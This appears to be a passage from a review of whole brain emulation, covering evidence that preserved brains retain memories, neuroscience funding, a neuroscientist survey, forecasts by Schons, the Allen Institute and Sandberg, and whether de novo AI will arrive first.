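All these tests assess a brain's appearance. Nobody has yet read a memory from a preserved brain, so we can only infer that tissue that looks intact still contains memories. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defend this inference by noting that long-term memories survive in surgical patients whose brains fall electrically silent during deep cooling, and in survivors of near-drowning in cold water. This suggests that memories are stored in the brain's structure, but it does not show which structures matter or whether fixation preserves them all.

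The most direct evidence that memory can survive preservation comes from worms. Radomski and Vita-More describe an experiment by Vita-More in which worms learned a behaviour, were stored frozen and still showed the behaviour after revival. Nobody has independently replicated it. Unlike the revived worms, a brain fixed with aldehyde cannot show what it remembers through behaviour, so researchers would have to work out its memories from a scan.

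Flies would be a good animal for a first attempt. Researchers could train 20 flies, each to avoid one of two odours chosen by coin toss, then preserve and scan their brains. A second team, not told which odour each fly had learned to avoid, would try to work it out from the fly's synapses. If they guessed, they would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time. The main difficulty would be telling the effects of training from ordinary differences between flies, which are large in the mushroom body. If the second team failed, the experiment alone could not show whether preservation had destroyed the memory, the microscope had not recorded it, or nobody yet knew how to read it.

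## Funding, expert surveys and forecasts of when emulation might arrive

Forecasts of when emulation will arrive depend on how many people work on it and how much funding they have. Fewer than 500 people work on emulation directly. Zanichelli and colleagues think the total is probably still under 5,000 when people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software are included. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience over the past ten years. Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period.

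### Who pays for the work

In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of neuroscience, launched BRAIN CONNECTS, a ten-year programme to develop ways of mapping whole brains. The first grants are worth about $150 million over five years. The goals are to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain (roughly 17 mm³) by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. In its latest call for projects, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, NIH asks for synapse-level maps in mice, but for humans and monkeys it asks only for maps of the fibres that run between brain regions. The programme could therefore meet all its goals without producing the kind of human map that an emulation needs.

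BRAIN CONNECTS is part of the wider BRAIN Initiative, whose budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to $321 million in 2025, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget*. Congress raised it to $429 million for 2026, the Society for Neuroscience (2026) reports. But $195 million of that comes from the 21st Century Cures Act, whose funding ends after the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative*. If Congress replaced none of it, the budget would fall by 45 percent, to $234 million. A group of 150 organisations has asked for $468 million. As of early December 2026, Congress had not settled the 2027 budget.

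Other organisations concentrate on particular steps. Janelia, Harvard and Google have worked since 2019 on recording and mapping the same zebrafish, at a cost of more than $10 million. The Allen Institute focuses on mouse cortex, and Eon Systems works on emulation itself. Schons reports that key people behind E11 Bio's barcoding method have suggested that $150 million over three years could produce several mouse connectomes. He thinks $300 million to $500 million is more likely.

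Some connectomics funding goes to imaging small samples rather than bigger brains. Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for FlyWire, now leads a $19 million effort to image such samples for biologists who lack the equipment. The Transmitter reports that he chose this over another "Mount Everest" connectome.

Europe's Human Brain Project ended in 2023. China's best-known contributions so far, BAAIWorm and two of the largest human-scale simulations, are in modelling and computing.

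### The survey of 312 neuroscientists

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) report the first formal survey of neuroscientists on how brains store long-term memories. They also asked when emulation would arrive. Between August and October 2024, they contacted researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces of memories, and offered them $75. They also contacted people listed in the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and offered them $20.

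The survey invitation reached 4,103 working addresses and received 312 responses, or 7.6 percent. 230 people finished the survey. The invitation described the survey as being about the neuroscience of memory and did not mention emulation, which makes it less likely that uploading enthusiasts were especially keen to respond.

Of those who answered, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. But only 45.6 percent agreed that someone could in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, even one that recorded every biomolecule, and 32.1 percent disagreed. Many respondents evidently think that memories are stored mainly in neural connections but that nobody could read them without further information. When Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked what else might be necessary,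 the most common answer was recordings of changing neural activity.

Respondents then estimated the chance that a brain preserved perfectly by aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the method that won the Brain Preservation Foundation's prizes, would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median estimate was 41 percent, though answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median was 30 percent among engram researchers and 50 percent in the conference group, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance.

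For an emulation that reproduced the animal's long-term memories, the median estimate was 40 percent if modellers had only the preserved brain and general data on the species. It rose to 62 percent if they also had recordings from the same animal's cells. These figures concern what is possible in theory, so they exclude the damage that delay causes in real human brains.

Finally, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that an emulation would exist. The medians were:

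| Animal | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The range in each row shows how uncertain a typical respondent was, not how much respondents disagreed. The dates are coarse because respondents chose from a list that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to 2137. About 10 percent of respondents thought there was less than a 10 percent chance that anyone would ever emulate a human brain.

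Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues set a high standard by defining an emulation as a digital version of a brain that behaves indistinguishably from the biological original. An emulation must therefore copy a particular individual. It must also be able to learn, because a real brain learns and the two would otherwise eventually behave differently.

All three researchers have ties to brain preservation. Kendziorra runs Tomorrow Biostasis, a company that preserves people after death, McKenzie works for Oregon Brain Preservation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book arguing that society should abolish death. A group that funds cryopreservation research paid for the survey. None of this could have changed the answers people gave, but it may have influenced the choice of questions, such as the assumption of perfect preservation. The low response rate is probably a bigger problem. If people who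 found the questions absurd quit before finishing, the forecast dates would be too early.

### Earlier dates from people in the field

Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects human emulation much sooner. His optimistic forecast is a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s and a human one in the late 2040s. His conservative forecast is 10 to 20 years later for the mouse and 20 to 50 years later for the human, which would put human emulation between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He estimates the cost at about $1 billion for the mouse and tens of billions for the human, but says it could easily be ten times higher.

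He is forecasting a generic brain, not a copy of a particular person. Modellers would combine data from many individuals, so the result would not have any one person's memories or personality. This accounts for part of the gap between his dates and the survey's.

The first step in his plan is an accurate model of a fly or a young fish, which he thinks would take three to eight years and about $100 million. Most of the money would go on 50 whole-brain recordings ($25 million) and connectomes of the same animals ($50 million). His budget has only question marks for the extra experiments needed to understand plasticity and interacting neuromodulators, although his definition of a faithful emulation includes both. A $100 million project might therefore produce only a frozen emulation.

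The human forecast depends on costs falling very fast. Schons treats a human brain as about 1,000 times as demanding as a mouse brain. If costs halve every two years, a thousandfold reduction takes

2 × log₂(1,000) ≈ 20 years

so a mouse emulation in 2035 would lead to a human one in 2055. To reach human emulation by 2048, costs would have to halve about every 16 months. Schons points out that the cost of DNA sequencing fell faster than that of computing. But he also calculates that with microscopes and storage at current prices, the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he expects the whole emulation to cost.

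An Allen Institute article gives similar dates, with fish and fly emulations in three to eight years and a human one "likely a few decades away". The article is not independent support, because it describes the 2025 report, which Schons led and Anton Arkhipov of the institute co-wrote. Another co-author, Philip Shiu, now works for Eon Systems.

These forecasts conflict with the survey even over small animals. Schons and the Allen Institute expect a fly or fish emulation by about 2034 at the latest, while the median neuroscientist gave only a 10 percent chance of a worm emulation by 2035. The survey's stricter definition may explain some of this, and the worm is hard to record despite its small size. Specialists probably also know more about recent advances and have more reason to be hopeful about their own work.

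### Sandberg's probability model

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, took a different approach in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014). He had a computer generate 100,000 possible futures, each with randomly chosen values for what nobody knows:

1. It picks a level of detail from the roadmap, usually close to level 5, and works out how much computing power an emulation needs.
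2. It picks a budget for computers between $1 million and $1 billion, then finds the year in which that budget buys enough power. Computers keep improving for a time but eventually level off.
3. It picks a year within the next 30 for serious work on scanning to begin. Scanning then takes about ten years to succeed, give or take ten.
4. It picks a date for the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model, with a much wider spread.

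Emulation arrives when the last of the three requirements does:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

In Sandberg's forecast, a quarter of the futures where emulation arrives have it by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Only 2.4 percent have it before 2040. He forecast a model made from a scan of a human brain and running in real time, which is closer to the survey's definition of emulation than to Schons's generic brain.

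The date of 2064 is the median only for the 80 percent of futures in which computers become powerful enough. The chance of emulation by 2064 is therefore 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, and it reaches 50 percent only around 2072. With an older set of data on computing costs, 51 percent of the futures never reach emulation, so the chance never reaches 50 percent. Even these figures assume that emulation is possible in principle and that the neuroscientific problems can be solved.

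The blog post *Computing Cost Floor Soon* objects that computing costs in an early version of Sandberg's model soon reached a permanent floor. Hardware was the last requirement to arrive in 56 percent of his simulated futures. That share now looks too high if neurons with a few compartments are detailed enough, since AI companies already own enough chips to hold an emulation at that level of detail. The model also leaves out the cost of scanning, which may be the largest expense. Sandberg says the model mostly combines his own guesses, but it is still useful for showing how much changing one guess changes the forecast.

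| Forecast | What it covers | Human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, median | Copy of an individual | 2125 |
| Schons, optimistic | Generic brain | Late 2040s |
| Schons, conservative | Generic brain | Late 2060s to late 2090s |
| Allen Institute | Not specified | A few decades from 2026 |
| Sandberg's model, if emulation ever arrives | Real-time model from a scan | 2064 |

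### Whether de novo AI will come first

De novo AI is AI that developers design and train, rather than copy from a particular brain. Most forecasts put human-level de novo AI well before human emulation. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The neuroscientists' median date for a human emulation is 78 years later.

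More recent forecasts of human-level AI tend to give earlier dates. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, described a scenario in which AI surpasses people at all mental work around the end of 2027. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) forecasts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Emulation researchers were already taking such dates seriously in 2023, when David Dalrymple, who had founded the Nemaload worm project, gave a workshop talk called "Rethinking Uploading Given 10-year AI Timelines", according to the Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report* (2023).

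There are good reasons to expect this order. AI developers can use any design that works, whereas emulation researchers have to find out how an existing brain works and reproduce it. A developer can test an idea on a computer within days, while a team needs years to record from a fish, scan it and proofread the tracings of its neurons. AI also attracts hundreds of billions of dollars, compared with a few hundred million for the whole BRAIN Initiative. Emulation depends on AI to trace neurons, so better AI helps emulation more directly than better brain maps help AI.

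### How much AI could speed up emulation

Human-level AI could make emulation possible far earlier than the survey's dates. The survey had no question about respondents' assumptions about AI, and many of them may have imagined neuroscience continuing at its usual pace. Besides tracing neurons and correcting errors in the tracings, AI could design experiments, write simulation software and search for the rules that link a neuron's structure to its activity.

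The gain would still depend on how much of the work AI could take over. If AI makes a fraction p of a project s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If analysis makes up 60 percent of a 20-year project and AI can do it 100 times faster, the project would take about 8.1 years, which is about 2.5 times faster. Even if the analysis were instant, 8 years of physical work would remain.

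Schons doubts that gains in single steps will multiply across the whole process, because the process has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue. Preparing and scanning tissue is slow, and so is growing neurons to study learning rules. Neurons grown in a dish must mature for one to three months before researchers can use them for this, and more money would not speed this up much.

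Testing also takes time. To find out whether an emulated mouse learns as a real one does over six months, researchers must observe a real mouse for six months, even if they could run the emulation faster. If the test revealed that the emulation was missing a molecule, they might have to label and scan another brain.

The 2026 forum post estimates that even with superhuman AI and about $10 billion, human emulation would take at least six months if nearly everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Its author wrote it with help from a language model and describes many of the numbers as rough, so it is better evidence about which steps cause delay than about how long they would take. Several years seems more likely if researchers first have to learn which molecules matter. But even if it took ten years, human emulation would arrive decades earlier than the survey suggests.

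### What would have to happen for emulation to come first

AI progress would probably have to stop or slow greatly for decades for human emulation to arrive before human-level AI. This might happen if governments agreed to halt it or if present methods reached a limit. A government halt would also have to allow the large computer clusters and specialised AI that emulation needs.

Emulation would need far more money as well. One possible source is people who worry about advanced AI and hope that emulations would be safer, but some of them have lost confidence in the idea. Schons says that this was his main motive at first, but that he is now less certain because AI is developing so fast. According to the forum post's calculations, spending on emulation before human-level AI arrives would reduce the risk of catastrophe very little for its cost.

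The biology would also have to allow modellers to infer most of a neuron's behaviour from its structure and a manageable number of molecular labels. If they needed hundreds of labels, or had to model proteins one by one, the extra work would use up much of whatever time a pause in AI had gained for emulation.

### How far to trust the dates

Forecasts in this field have a poor record. In 2009 Henry Markram predicted an artificial human brain within ten years, and Dalrymple expected someone to emulate the worm *C. elegans* by 2020. Neither happened, though both men knew the subject well. Forecasters have little to compare emulation with, and Sandberg argues that nobody can tell how hard it is to turn a scan into a working model until much of that work is done.

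Small changes in a question's wording can also move the forecast date by decades. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50 percent chance moved from 2047 to 2116, nine years before the neuroscientists' date for human emulation. Forecasts of emulation could likewise depend on how the question defines the term. A public forecasting question that accepted any running model of a whole brain connected to a body might have counted Eon's fly in March 2026, while one that required the fly to learn and to match a particular animal could stay open for many years.

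The forecasts for small animals are more useful because people can check them soon. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says that models of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, for a little over $100 million. If a team gets that money and still cannot predict how a fly or fish responds to new stimulation by the mid-2030s, Schons's dates for mice and humans should move later too. If nobody provides the money, a missed date will be much weaker evidence about whether emulation is possible.
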